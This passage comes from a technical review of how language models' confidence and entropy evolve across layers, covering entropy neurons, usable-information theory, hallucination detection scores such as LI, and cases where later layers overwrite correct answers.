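Results on four other datasets were less clear. Phi-2's accuracy kept rising through the late layers, so improvements in calibration were hard to separate from improvements in the answers. Calibration can also be poor at the last layer. Llama-3-8B had a final-layer ECE of 0.30 on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

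It is also unclear how much of the earlier overconfidence comes from the model and how much from the lens. At layers 20 to 22, Phi-2's mean confidence is above 0.9 but its accuracy stays at 0.21, which suggests that the lens produces the same letter for nearly every question. Lens bias could easily cause this. Repeating the experiment with a tuned lens would help to separate the two.

A layer can also be confident among the four letters without having low entropy over the whole vocabulary. Suppose an intermediate layer gives "A" a probability of 0.009, gives the other three letters 0.001 in total, and spreads the remaining 0.99 across thousands of other tokens. "A" has 90 percent of the probability among the letters, yet the predictive entropy is high. The layer can therefore look overconfident on this benchmark and very uncertain on an entropy profile.

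### A direction that changes calibration

Joshi and colleagues also looked for a part of the residual stream that controls the correction. They took the change made by each of Phi-2's last three layers, scaled it to length one, and averaged the three:

c(ℓ) = (h(ℓ) − h(ℓ−1)) / ‖h(ℓ) − h(ℓ−1)‖

ĉ = ( c(29) + c(30) + c(31) ) / 3

They call ĉ the calibration direction. Adding a small multiple of it to the stream, h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ) + ηĉ, lowered ECE and MCE in the upper layers without reducing accuracy. A direction computed from the humanities questions also worked on the other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA.

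The same procedure gave no consistent improvement in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B or Mistral-7B. The improvement in Phi-2 also has a simpler possible explanation than a dedicated mechanism for controlling confidence. Adding any fixed vector tends to increase the norm of the residual stream. The final normalization then shrinks everything else, including the parts that distinguish one answer from another. This lowers confidence, which reduces ECE in an overconfident layer. Adding random vectors of the same length would test this explanation. If they worked equally well, the direction itself would not be special.

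### Entropy neurons

Researchers have traced a similar effect of normalization to individual neurons. A neuron is one unit of a feed-forward block. It computes a number, its activation, multiplies a fixed output vector by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied a few neurons in the last layer that have large output vectors but almost no direct effect on the logits. Earlier work had named them entropy neurons.

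These neurons add to directions that the unembedding maps almost to zero. A singular value decomposition of the unembedding ranks the directions of the stream by how strongly the unembedding scales them. In GPT-2 Small, the stream has 768 directions, and the scaling drops almost to zero at around the 755th. The study calls the remaining dozen or so an effective null space.

The effect is the opposite of the cancellation in the previous section's toy model. If a neuron adds (0, 3, 3, 3) to a stream of (3, 0, 0, 0), the normalization divides by a larger number, and the entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.83 nats while the ranking of the tokens stays the same.

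To test this mechanism in GPT-2 Small, the team replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed. They then repeated the replacement with the normalization factor held fixed. For 100 random neurons, the loss changed by about the same amount both times. For six entropy neurons, it changed much less with the factor fixed, so most of these neurons' effect on the loss came through the normalization. The team also found entropy neurons in the Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma and Llama 2 models.

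These neurons are especially active in repeated text, where a model can copy the next token from the earlier occurrence and becomes very confident. When researchers stopped one neuron in GPT-2 Small from exceeding its usual activation during a repeat, the output entropy fell by up to 70 percent. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly increased the loss on correct predictions but prevented large losses on confident errors.

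The neuron could produce this pattern, which Stolfo and colleagues describe as hedging, without detecting errors. Lowering the probability of a correct token from 0.99 to 0.90 increases the loss by only 0.10 nats. When the top token is wrong, raising the probability of the correct one from 0.001 to 0.01 reduces the loss by 2.3 nats. Reducing confidence on every prediction would therefore have much the same effect.

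Later work found that entropy neurons sometimes change a model's answer, but rarely. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models false statements such as "Paris is the capital of Italy" and asked them to complete the same sentence. Disabling the entropy neurons made copying from the context somewhat more common. In Phi-1.5, 2.5 percent of answers that had matched neither the context nor the model's own knowledge switched to the context, compared with 0.3 percent when the team disabled random neurons. Of the answers that had come from the model's own knowledge, 99.5 percent stayed the same. In Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, the effect differed less from that of disabling random neurons.

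Entropy neurons also do not obviously explain why chat models differ in confidence from their pretrained base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, before and after post-training. The comparison does not rule out a difference in how strongly the neurons activate.

The directions that the unembedding ignores have other uses too. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) gave models passages that contradict well-known facts and measured how often the models preferred the passage's answer. They took the residual stream's components along the weakest 5 percent of directions and shuffled them between token positions at layers 20 to 23. This lowered the rate in Qwen3-8B from 88 to 22 percent, while a comparable shuffle of other directions lowered it only to 81 percent. Recall of facts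 without a passage hardly changed. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell less, from 83 to 65 percent.

A logit lens reveals almost none of the information in these components, but they add to the vector's length and so affect the entropy measured with the lens. If a model stores more information from a passage in these components, its intermediate entropy could rise for a reason unrelated to uncertainty about the next token.

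The evidence is mixed on whether entropy neurons cause the whole late correction. Most of the fall in Phi-2's confidence after layer 28 comes at the last layer, which fits that explanation. But Joshi and colleagues found that their calibration direction is spread across many directions and not concentrated in the null space. They also removed the weakest 5, 10 and 15 percent of directions from the unembedding, which changed ECE only slightly, with no consistent increase or decrease. This second test is weak evidence about entropy neurons because they act through the normalization, which the test leaves unchanged. Disabling the neurons in Phi-2 and measuring ECE again would be more informative.

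### Which layer to trust

Confidence read from an intermediate layer may be a worse estimate of accuracy than confidence read from the final layer. On the STEM questions, layer 28 of Phi-2 is about as accurate as the final layer but overstates its accuracy by 33 percentage points, compared with 6 for the final layer. Joshi and colleagues therefore advise caution about relying on intermediate layers. Their advice applies to systems that stop the computation early to save time, since these would stop before most of the overconfidence is corrected.

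The advantage of the last layer may be smaller in models trained to reason. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that such training can make a model's responses overconfident, and that the overconfidence grows as output entropy collapses. Adding a reward for higher entropy reduced the overconfidence. None of the four models in the layer-by-layer study is a reasoning model of this kind, so it is unclear whether the late correction persists after such training.

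Changes in calibration across layers don't determine which layer best separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose that, at layer 28, two correct answers have confidences of 0.99 and 0.98 and two wrong ones have 0.95 and 0.94. Both correct answers rank above both wrong ones, so AUROC is 1, but ECE is 0.465. By the last layer, the correct answers have confidences of 0.53 and 0.50 and the wrong ones 0.52 and 0.51. Average confidence is now close to accuracy, so ECE is only 0.015. But AUROC has dropped to 0.5, which means confidence no longer helps find the errors. AUROC could equally rise if late layers lowered confidence mostly on wrong answers. Joshi and colleagues report accuracy, ECE and MCE for each layer but not AUROC, so their results fit either case.

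Their ECE measurements are also based on each layer's own answer rather than the model's final one. If layer 24 favours "B" and the model finally outputs "C", the ECE at layer 24 depends on whether "B" is right. An error detector has to predict whether "C" is right, and high confidence in "B" at layer 24 might be a useful sign that "C" is wrong.

Entropy neurons rarely change the order of the tokens at a given position, but they can still change AUROC, which depends on how answers to different questions rank by confidence. If these neurons are more active on some questions than on others, they can change that ranking without changing any of the answers.

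*INTRYGUE* (2026) presents evidence that entropy neurons in the final layer can make correct, well-supported answers look more doubtful than they should when models answer from retrieved documents. Attention heads that copy from the document support correct answers and lower the entropy, but they also activate the entropy neurons, which raise it again. The paper corrects for this by adjusting the output entropy according to how active the copying heads are. This matched or beat a broad set of other methods in most of its tests on six models. Measuring entropy just before the last layer would avoid the effect of these neurons, but it would also miss any useful evidence that layer adds.

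## How the output distribution can lose information about correctness

Suppose a model answers two questions, and each time its final layer assigns probability 0.9 to its answer and 0.1 to one alternative. For one question, entropy falls in the early layers and stays low. For the other, it stays high until the last few layers and then drops. Someone who sees only the output has to trust the two answers equally, which is a mistake if the model is right more often after one entropy profile than after the other.

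Two hundred questions could all end in this distribution, with entropy falling early for 100 of them and late for the other 100. If 90 answers in the early group are correct but only 60 in the late group, the entropy profile provides information about correctness beyond what the output provides. If 75 are correct in each group, the profile adds no such information. Overall accuracy is 75 percent in both cases, so the final distribution can't be used to distinguish them.

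### Splitting the information into two parts

Mutual information, written I(X; Y), is the average reduction in the entropy of one quantity from learning another. Let C be correctness (right or wrong), E the entropy profile and P the final distribution. The chain rule of information theory gives

I(C; E, P) = I(C; P) + I(C; E | P)

The left side is the information about correctness that the profile and the final distribution provide together. On the right, I(C; P) is the information the final distribution provides alone, and I(C; E | P) is what the profile adds once the final distribution is known.

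In the example, 75 percent of the answers are right, so correctness has an entropy of 0.811 bits given only the final distribution. (Bits are the unit for base-2 logarithms, and one nat is 1.44 bits.) Given the profile as well, the entropy is 0.469 bits for the early group and 0.971 bits for the late group, an average of 0.720. The last term is therefore 0.811 − 0.720 = 0.091 bits. It would be zero if each group had 75 correct answers.

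The last term cannot be negative. The dispute is over whether it is above zero and, if so, large enough to matter. A high value of I(C; E) does not settle this, because the profile may only duplicate information already in the output.

### What the data processing inequality allows

The data processing inequality says that no computation on data can increase the data's mutual information with anything else. Let A be the correct answer and S the full set of layer states, meaning the vectors at every layer and every token position. The model computes P from S, so

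I(A; P) ≤ I(A; S)

The same holds with correctness C in place of A. The set has to include every position because attention moves information between positions. The vector at one position in layer 15 may lack a fact that layer 20 brings in from another position, so a single vector can contain less information about the correct answer than the output does.

It is tempting to conclude that entropy from an earlier layer must be more informative than the output. But the entropy at layer 15, H(15), is also computed from S, so it satisfies an inequality of the same form:

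I(A; H(15)) ≤ I(A; S)

The inequality sets the same upper limit on how much information about correctness the final distribution and the intermediate entropy can carry, so it doesn't show which carries more. The entropy probably falls much further short of that limit because it is a single number. For example, swapping the probabilities of a right token and a wrong one changes which token is more likely but not the entropy.

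The inequality also permits equality, so it does not prove that the output has lost anything.

### An ordering of observation points

In November 2026, Liang and colleagues used the same reasoning to order the places where one can observe a model's uncertainty. They distinguish four objects, each of which determines the next:

1. The updates that individual attention heads and feed-forward blocks add to the residual stream.
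2. The hidden vector, which is the sum of those updates and the initial embedding.
3. The token distribution, which comes from normalizing and unembedding the vector.
4. The distribution over meanings, which comes from grouping sampled answers that say the same thing.

Summing removes the record of which component contributed what, normalization removes the vector's length, and grouping removes differences in wording. Whether a loss matters depends on the purpose. If two hidden vectors give the same token distribution but one precedes a right answer and the other a wrong one, no method that uses only the token distribution can tell the answers apart.

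This ordering compares different kinds of object at the same layer. The vector at layer 15 determines the token distribution decoded from it, and the last vector determines the final distribution. Both distributions are objects of the third kind, so we can't infer from the ordering whether the entropy at layer 15 contains any information that the final distribution lacks.

### Whether the output loses anything at all

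Strictly speaking, the output probably loses no information. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last token position. The proof uses the fact that a transformer with suitable activation functions is a real-analytic function of its weights. This means that the distance between two prompts' final vectors is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The first case is impossible because one can construct weights that separate the two prompts. Random initialization therefore has zero probability of landing in that set, and a finite number of training steps does not move the model into it. The team also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same vector.

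*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) sketches an extension of this proof from the final vector to the final distribution. If the final distribution identifies the prompt, it also determines everything the model computes from that prompt, including the entropy profile. Then I(C; E | P) is exactly zero, and the two questions in the opening example could not have had exactly the same final distribution.

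This is compatible with the losses that Liang and colleagues describe. Different vectors can give the same token distribution, as a vector and its double do. But two actual prompts almost surely don't produce such vectors.

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but real models round their numbers, which can make slightly different distributions identical. Many services also report only the top few probabilities. Still, a good deal of information survives in practice. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) recover hidden prompts from the next-token probabilities over several generation steps. Their method uses a linear map to compress each full distribution without loss, which is possible because a model's outputs lie in a space with far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens.

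But identifying the prompt doesn't establish whether the answer is right. Someone who inferred from the probabilities that the question was about hydrochloric acid would still need to know some chemistry to judge the answer. Mutual information includes everything that an observer with unlimited computation and a perfect answer key could extract. The zero is therefore correct but of little practical use, and the question should be what a realistic predictor can extract.

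### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to such a predictor. One first chooses a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The uncertainty about Y given X is the lowest average loss that any member f of the family achieves:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log f[X](Y)

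(Strictly, it is the infimum, since the family may approach a lowest value without reaching it.) Usable information is the reduction in this loss compared with having no input, written ∅:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. V must also include predictors that ignore their input, so that usable information is never negative.

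Their main example is an encrypted message. The encrypted text and the plain text have the same mutual information with the topic, because unlimited computation could break the code. But an ordinary text classifier can predict the topic from the plain text and almost nothing from the encrypted text, so decryption creates usable information.

Xu and colleagues call this a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) more accurately describes the computation as making existing information more usable without adding any, so the inequality still holds. The inequality is a theorem about mutual information, not about restricted predictors.

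A small example shows usable information appearing and disappearing again. Let a and b be two random bits, and let Y be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Three successive layers store the following:

| Layer | Stored vector | Mutual information with Y | Usable by a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (a, b) | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 2 | (a, Y) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 3 | (a, b) | 1 bit | 0 bits |

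Every step is reversible, so the mutual information never changes. A linear classifier fails on (a, b) because a higher b makes Y more likely when a is 0 and less likely when a is 1. At layer 2, the classifier needs only the second component. Layer 3 then puts the same information back into a form the classifier can't use.

A language model might process evidence about its own answers in the same way. Its middle layers could represent a conflict between two candidate answers in a form that entropy or a simple probe can detect, and later layers could re-encode that conflict while producing one token. The final distribution would then have lost usable information about correctness, even though the prompt could still be identified from it.

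The term to measure is now I_V(E → C | P), the usable information about correctness that the profile E adds to the final distribution P. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) show in *Conditional probing* that this kind of quantity can be estimated by taking the performance of a probe on P and E together and subtracting that of a probe on P alone.

Conditional probing can give a different answer from training separate probes on E and P and comparing their scores. Hewitt and colleagues looked for part-of-speech information in ELMo, an early language model, and used its basic word embeddings as the baseline. With separate probes, the advantage over the baseline fell from 0.20 bits in one layer to 0.16 in the next. With conditional probes, it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. Much of the apparent loss was information that the word embeddings already contained. Similarly, an entropy profile could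 predict correctness less well than the final distribution and still improve predictions when combined with it.

The result always depends on the family of predictors. An entropy profile may improve a linear probe because the probe can't compute the same information from P, even though a large network could. Such a gain can be useful in an error detector, but it would not show that the output lacks the information.

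### What the hidden vector adds in practice

Liang and colleagues measured usable information in this sense. They took 3,000 questions from each of three benchmarks (TriviaQA, MMLU and PopQA, which asks about named entities) and recorded each model's most probable answer. They then fed each answer back to the model using teacher forcing and read the model's internals.

They gave a probe four sets of features, each containing the previous one. The smallest had eight statistics about the meanings of sampled answers. The next added ten statistics of the output probabilities, such as the average token entropy and the gap between the top two logits. The third added a compressed hidden vector from layer 17, and the last added attention patterns and the sizes of the updates. The AUROC for predicting correctness on two of the benchmarks was as follows:

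| Features up to | PopQA: Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | PopQA: Qwen2.5-7B base | PopQA: Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | MMLU: Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | MMLU: Qwen2.5-7B base | MMLU: Llama-3.1-8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings | 0.922 | 0.909 | 0.893 | 0.796 | 0.796 | 0.768 |
| Output probabilities | 0.929 | 0.906 | 0.899 | 0.803 | 0.800 | 0.773 |
| Hidden vector | 0.965 | 0.912 | 0.907 | 0.807 | 0.797 | 0.774 |
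| Component updates | 0.960 | 0.921 | 0.913 | 0.807 | 0.800 | 0.775 |

AUROC mostly rises from top to bottom, as the ordering predicts, but usually by less than 0.01. The main exception is the instruction-tuned Qwen model on PopQA, where the hidden vector adds 0.036. In three places AUROC falls when the probe receives more features. Extra features can't remove information, so these drops must come from the probe, which has to fit more inputs with limited training examples.

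The gain from the hidden vector may also partly reflect how much information the probe received, not just the use of an earlier layer. The probe received ten summary statistics of the output, but the hidden vector gave it 128 numbers for the Qwen models and 512 for Llama. Those numbers very likely show what the question is about, which helps predict correctness because some topics are harder than others. The full final distribution would show much of this too, but average entropy and similar statistics don't. Giving the probe the last layer's vector, or the full set of logits, would separate the effect of depth from the effect of having more numbers.

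One of the features, the "token-entropy profile", tracks entropy at the output across the tokens of the answer, not across layers. The experiment therefore gives an idea of how much information might be available inside the model, while other work tests its added value directly.

Liang and colleagues also examined whether the unembedding discards evidence about correctness. They split the hidden vector into the directions that the unembedding uses strongly and those that it barely uses. On TriviaQA, the weak directions contained 22 percent of the vector's squared length in the Qwen models and 4 percent in Llama. A probe on the weak directions alone predicted correctness well, but a probe on the whole vector was barely better than one on the strong directions. The evidence in the weak directions therefore mostly duplicates evidence in the strong directions, which the unembedding can express.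 This makes it less likely that unique evidence is lost in the last step from vector to probabilities.

### Adding up the effect of context across layers

Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, bring usable information and intermediate readouts together in one score. They study models that receive a passage and a question, where the passage may or may not contain the answer. Their layer-wise information score (LI) takes four steps:

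1. Feed the model the question without the passage. At each layer, decode a distribution at every position with the model's own unembedding, and record −log₂ of the probability of the token that actually comes next in the question. Average over the question's tokens.
2. Do the same with the passage placed before the question.
3. At each layer, subtract the loss with the passage from the loss without it.
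4. Add the differences over all layers.

In symbols,

I(ℓ) = loss(ℓ; question alone) − loss(ℓ; question after passage)

LI = I(1) + I(2) + … + I(L)

A positive I(ℓ) means that the passage makes the question's wording easier to predict at layer ℓ. The following invented example has only three layers:

| Layer | Loss without passage (bits) | Loss with passage (bits) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
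| 1 | 14.0 | 17.0 | −3.0 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 8.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 (last) | 5.0 | 3.8 | +1.2 |
| **LI** | | | **−1.3** |

At the last layer the passage helps, but the first layer makes the total negative.

LI scores the question, so it needs no labelled examples or generated answer. Its second pass covers only the short question, so Kim and colleagues estimate that the method takes 1.01 to 1.16 times the computation of a single pass. They estimate about 100 times for semantic entropy, which samples many answers and measures how much their meanings vary.

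The loss in steps 1 and 2, which they call "predictive conditional entropy", differs from Shannon entropy. A layer that assigns high probability to the wrong token has low entropy but a high loss. The two are equal on average only when the tokens are drawn from the layer's own distribution, which is not the case for a question written by someone else. LI therefore measures how well each layer predicts a given text, and a sum of changes in predictive entropy could behave quite differently.

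LI is also not usable information as Xu and colleagues define it. Their definition uses the best predictor from a family whose members can ignore the input, whereas LI uses one fixed readout per layer, which cannot ignore the passage. Usable information can be negative for a single example, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes, but its average cannot be. On QuAC, a dataset of conversational questions about a passage, LI averages between −4 and −5 when the prompt has no instruction. Adding a relevant passage is unlikely to destroy that much information, so the negative values probably reflect the readout more than a real loss of information.

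### What the experiments on LI found

Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Phi-3 models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, mostly the smallest. The benefit of the passage rose and fell repeatedly with depth. They interpret this as models both creating and losing usable information between layers. This is plausible, but a readout whose quality varies across layers would produce a similar pattern.

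The main test was to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. It used two conversational datasets, QuAC and CoQA, and a third, CondaQA, that tests negation, with equal numbers of each kind of question. LI had a higher AUROC on all three datasets than the other methods, which included output entropy, semantic entropy, and the loss difference read at the first or last layer alone. The comparison with the last layer is the most relevant here because the two methods differ only in which layers they use.

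A story about a fish named Asta shows how the scores behave. A reader can answer "What was the name of the fish?" from the story, but not "Were they excited?".

| Instruction | Question | Last layer | LI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this answerable?" | Name of the fish | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| "Is this answerable?" | Were they excited? | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Answer or say "don't know" | Name of the fish | 0.3 | −0.7 |
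| Answer or say "don't know" | Were they excited? | −0.3 | −1.4 |
| None | Name of the fish | 1.2 | −6.8 |
| None | Were they excited? | 0.2 | −7.7 |

With each instruction, the unanswerable question has the lower LI. But the instruction changes LI far more than answerability does. The model correctly named the fish with an LI of −6.8 and wrongly answered the other question with an LI of −1.4, so no single threshold would work across prompts.

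The separation can also be tiny. On 100 QuAC examples with the instruction "Is this question answerable?", LI averaged 0.322 for answerable questions and 0.321 for unanswerable ones. The instruction "Do you like your answer?" gave the widest gap, 0.161 against −0.023. There is no obvious reason for it to work best, and with so few examples the ranking of the instructions may well be noise.

Kim and colleagues also compared LI with probes on single layers, using two more question sets. The figures are classification accuracies in percent:

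| Method | SQuAD, no instruction | SQuAD, "Is this answerable?" | Natural Questions, no instruction | Natural Questions, "Is this answerable?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LI, all layers | 74.8 | 76.4 | 55.9 | 57.3 |
| Last-layer probe | 51.8 | 59.4 | 55.2 | 56.3 |
| First-layer probe | 26.1 | 31.0 | 17.0 | 21.1 |

LI leads by 23 points on SQuAD without an instruction, but by less than one point on Natural Questions. Even the large lead does not show that the gain comes from using more layers, because a probe on hidden vectors and a difference in token loss are different kinds of measurement.

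The first-layer figures also raise doubts about the comparison. If a two-way classifier is right 17 percent of the time, reversing all its decisions would make it right 83 percent of the time, far better than LI. Either the task was not a plain two-way choice or something went wrong with the probes, and in both cases the last-layer figures are hard to interpret.

### From unanswerable questions to wrong answers

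Detecting unanswerable questions is not the same as detecting wrong answers. A model can give a wrong answer to an answerable question, and it can respond correctly to an unanswerable one by saying that the passage doesn't contain the answer. Suppose a model's responses to 200 questions divide like this:

| | Correct response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 70 | 30 |
| Unanswerable | 80 (it declines) | 20 (it invents an answer) |

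A perfect answerability detector flags all 100 unanswerable questions. This means it flags 20 of the 50 wrong responses but also 80 of the 150 correct ones. Its AUROC for finding errors is 0.43, worse than guessing. If the model never declined to answer, its responses to all 100 unanswerable questions would be wrong, and the same detector would have an AUROC of 0.88. The value of answerability as a reliability signal therefore depends on how often the model declines, and developers now train many models to decline.

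Kim and colleagues report some evidence about correctness itself. On 100 QuAC examples with the instruction "Are you certain about the answer?", LI averaged 0.467 for correct answers to answerable questions and 0.019 for incorrect ones. For unanswerable questions, it averaged 0.509 when the model rightly declined to answer and −0.058 when it invented an answer. Average LI was therefore clearly higher for correct responses to both kinds of question. However, an answerability detector would need lower scores for unanswerable questions, and correct refusals had the highest average. These results are averages over a small sample with one instruction and no AUROC, and they do not show whether LI adds information beyond the output probabilities.

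LI sums over all layers with equal weight, including early ones where the logit lens often shows fragments or simply repeats the input token. Losses at these layers are large. A layer with no preference among 32,000 tokens has a loss of about 15 bits, and a layer that is confident in the wrong token can have more. A shift of a few bits at an early layer can therefore outweigh all the changes near the output, as in the invented example.

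Kim and colleagues found that layer 6 alone strongly separated answerable from unanswerable questions, but they preferred the full sum because signals from single layers were unstable. A strong signal at layer 6 suggests a simpler explanation, though. Answerable questions may share more words with their passages, which makes those words easier to predict. Comparing LI with a count of shared words would test this. Repeating the sum with a tuned lens, or without the early layers, would show how much of the score depends on poor readouts.

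These doubts are about what LI measures, but a score can be useful even when its interpretation is unclear. LI has since been used as the score in a method based on conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to control an error rate.

### Does intermediate entropy bound output entropy?

A different theoretical argument for looking inside the model comes from Gao, Gong and colleagues, in *FLUE*, a paper from the 2025 AAAI conference. They propose that, for layers close enough to the last one, the entropy of the hidden states is an approximate upper bound on the entropy of the output:

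H(next token) ≲ H(hidden state) + δ

where δ is a small positive constant and both entropies are averages over possible settings of the model's weights. If this applied to the entropies on an entropy profile, a low value in a late layer would guarantee a low value at the output.

The idea behind such a bound is short. Write Y for the next token and h for the hidden state. For quantities with a countable set of values, the entropy of Y is at most the joint entropy of Y and h, so

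H(Y) ≤ H(Y, h) = H(h) + H(Y | h)

The bound follows if H(Y | h) is below δ. Gao and colleagues assume that H(Y | h) becomes very small in late layers because hidden states there are increasingly informative about the output.

However, the next token may still be uncertain given a late hidden state, which determines only the next-token distribution. If a model gives "heads" and "tails" a probability of 0.5 each, H(Y | h) is 0.69 nats even at the last layer, so the assumption fails when the output is uncertain. For one model with fixed weights and a fixed prompt, the hidden state has only one possible value, so its entropy is zero. H(Y | h) then equals the whole output entropy, and the inequality reduces to the output entropy being no greater than itself.

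Hidden states are also lists of continuous numbers, and the paper estimates their entropy from probability densities. This kind of entropy can be negative, and it depends on the scale of the numbers. Dividing every component of a 4,096-component vector by ten lowers the entropy by about 9,400 nats, even though the final normalization would remove the change before it reached the output. The derivation above does not hold for this kind of entropy.

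Most importantly for entropy profiles, the proposition is about how much the hidden state varies across random draws, not the spread of one decoded distribution. No bound of this form holds for predictive entropy in general, because the last layer can raise entropy, as entropy neurons do. Even a valid upper bound would not help much with confident errors. It would guarantee low output entropy whenever the intermediate entropy is low, but it would give no information about an answer whose entropy is high at layer 20 and low at the output.

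The paper's detection method can work even if the bound fails. It picks a run of late layers with similar hidden states, mixes their readouts with random weights, and treats the mixtures as outputs from several slightly different models. A learned time-series model then turns the uncertainty of the individual tokens into a score for the whole answer. Averaged over eight models, the method's AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.808, compared with 0.767 for semantic entropy. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, the method averaged 0.770 and semantic entropy averaged 0.869. With Llama-3.1-8B, the method reached 0.659 on TriviaQA, well below the 0.850 of an output-entropy score averaged over the answer's tokens.

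## When later layers overwrite a correct answer or repair a wrong one

Entropy at an earlier layer can show that an answer is doubtful without showing what the right answer is. In the hydrochloric acid example, a layer that divides the probability evenly between several gases gives a reason to check the final answer but doesn't indicate which gas is correct. If the layer instead gives hydrogen chloride 0.9 and later layers replace it with hydrogen gas, the right answer can be decoded from the earlier layer, but the entropy there is low. Someone without an answer key can't tell which of the two confident predictions to believe.

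Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, measured how often a right answer is decodable before a model gives a wrong one. They asked eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters 500 PopQA questions each. They counted a failure as readable if, in the middle layers, the right answer's first token reached a higher probability than the first tokens of up to eight other answers of the same type, such as other cities. With the logit lens, 23 to 42 percent of failures were readable. A random guess among nine tokens would pass this test about 11 percent of the time. Only 10 to 16 percent of failures were readable with all three methods they tried.

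The test looks for a token from the right answer, so it can't warn of errors on new questions, where that answer is unknown. Getting the first token right also doesn't guarantee that the full answer is correct. When the team strengthened the right token at the last layer, it ranked first in at least 83 percent of failures for every model, but the full answer was correct in only 30 to 38 percent.

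The output can be as informative as the middle layers. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) studied near misses, questions that a model answers wrongly but gets right when it sees four options. At the layer where answers first become readable, the model's hidden vector was often already close to the average vector for the right answer. The right answer's rank by this closeness separated near misses from real gaps in knowledge with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82 in four models. Its rank in the final distribution did about as well, at 0.77 to 0.82. Both ranks require an answer key. The model's confidence in its reply does not, but it reached only 0.49 to 0.66.

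### Prompts with false examples

The classic evidence that later layers overwrite correct answers comes from Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*. They gave models classification tasks with up to 40 labelled examples in the prompt and swapped the labels consistently, so that, for example, every plant was labelled "sport" and every sport "animal". The model then had to classify a new item, and only the item's true label counted as correct. The study covered eleven models, including GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B, and fourteen datasets on topics such as sentiment and hate speech.

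GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate with 40 false examples than with 40 true ones. Its errors came mostly from imitating the false examples. On tasks with more than two labels, the false examples doubled how often the model chose the swapped label.

The team then used the logit lens to measure accuracy at every layer. Accuracy in the early layers was similar with true and false examples. The two accuracies diverged at what the study calls critical layers, which were nearly the same for every dataset. In GPT-J, they diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy rose with true examples and fell with false ones.

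Early exit means decoding an answer at an intermediate layer and skipping the remaining layers. It is usually used to save computation, but here it tests whether later layers overwrite correct answers. With false examples in the prompt, exiting GPT-J at layer 16 was more accurate than running the full model on all but one dataset. Exiting Llama-2-7B at layer 19 was more accurate on all fourteen.

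To find the cause, the team removed parts of GPT-J after layer 16:

| Removed after layer 16 | Accuracy, false examples | Accuracy, true examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Feed-forward blocks | 38.0% | 65.8% |
| Attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Both | 47.7% | 64.0% |

Removing the attention heads helped almost as much as removing the layers. Some of these heads attend to earlier examples of the same class as the new item and raise the probability of those examples' labels. Halawi and colleagues call them false induction heads. Disabling five of them, chosen on a toy task, reduced the accuracy gap between true and false examples by an average of 38.9 percent across the fourteen datasets. Disabling five random heads barely reduced the gap.

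Late heads don't explain all of the accuracy lost to false examples. Even with everything after layer 16 removed, accuracy was 16 points lower with false examples than with true ones. In GPT-NeoX, a larger model, removing the late heads reduced accuracy with false examples from 45.2 to 44.4 percent.

The early answers also depended on the meaning of the labels. When the team replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", early exit did no better than chance. The middle layers were probably using the ordinary meaning of "positive" to classify reviews, before the examples in the prompt had much effect.

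The accuracy figures are calibrated, too. On a two-label task, a layer counts as right if the true label's probability is above that label's median across the dataset. This corrects for a layer's general preference for one label, but a layer can count as right on a prompt even when its top label is wrong.

### Newer models

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, reports a similar reversal in Llama-3.2-1B. The prompt had eight examples, all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. At layers 9 to 11 of 16, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" almost every time, but by layer 14 it never did.

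However, accuracy also fell with a balanced set of examples, from nearly 100 percent to 49 percent. Liu scored only items whose answer was "dog", so a lens that favoured "dog" on every input at those layers would also score 100 percent. The evidence that attention causes the final error is better. When Liu replaced the attention outputs in five layers with those from a matching prompt with correct labels, 89 percent of the lost probability returned. The failure also occurs in a larger model, Qwen3-8B, which scored 86 percent with balanced examples and 0 percent when every label was "cat".

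*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) traces wrong counts to feed-forward blocks, rather than attention, that replace a correct number. In one model, disabling the responsible block changed some wrong answers to other wrong numbers but never produced the right one.

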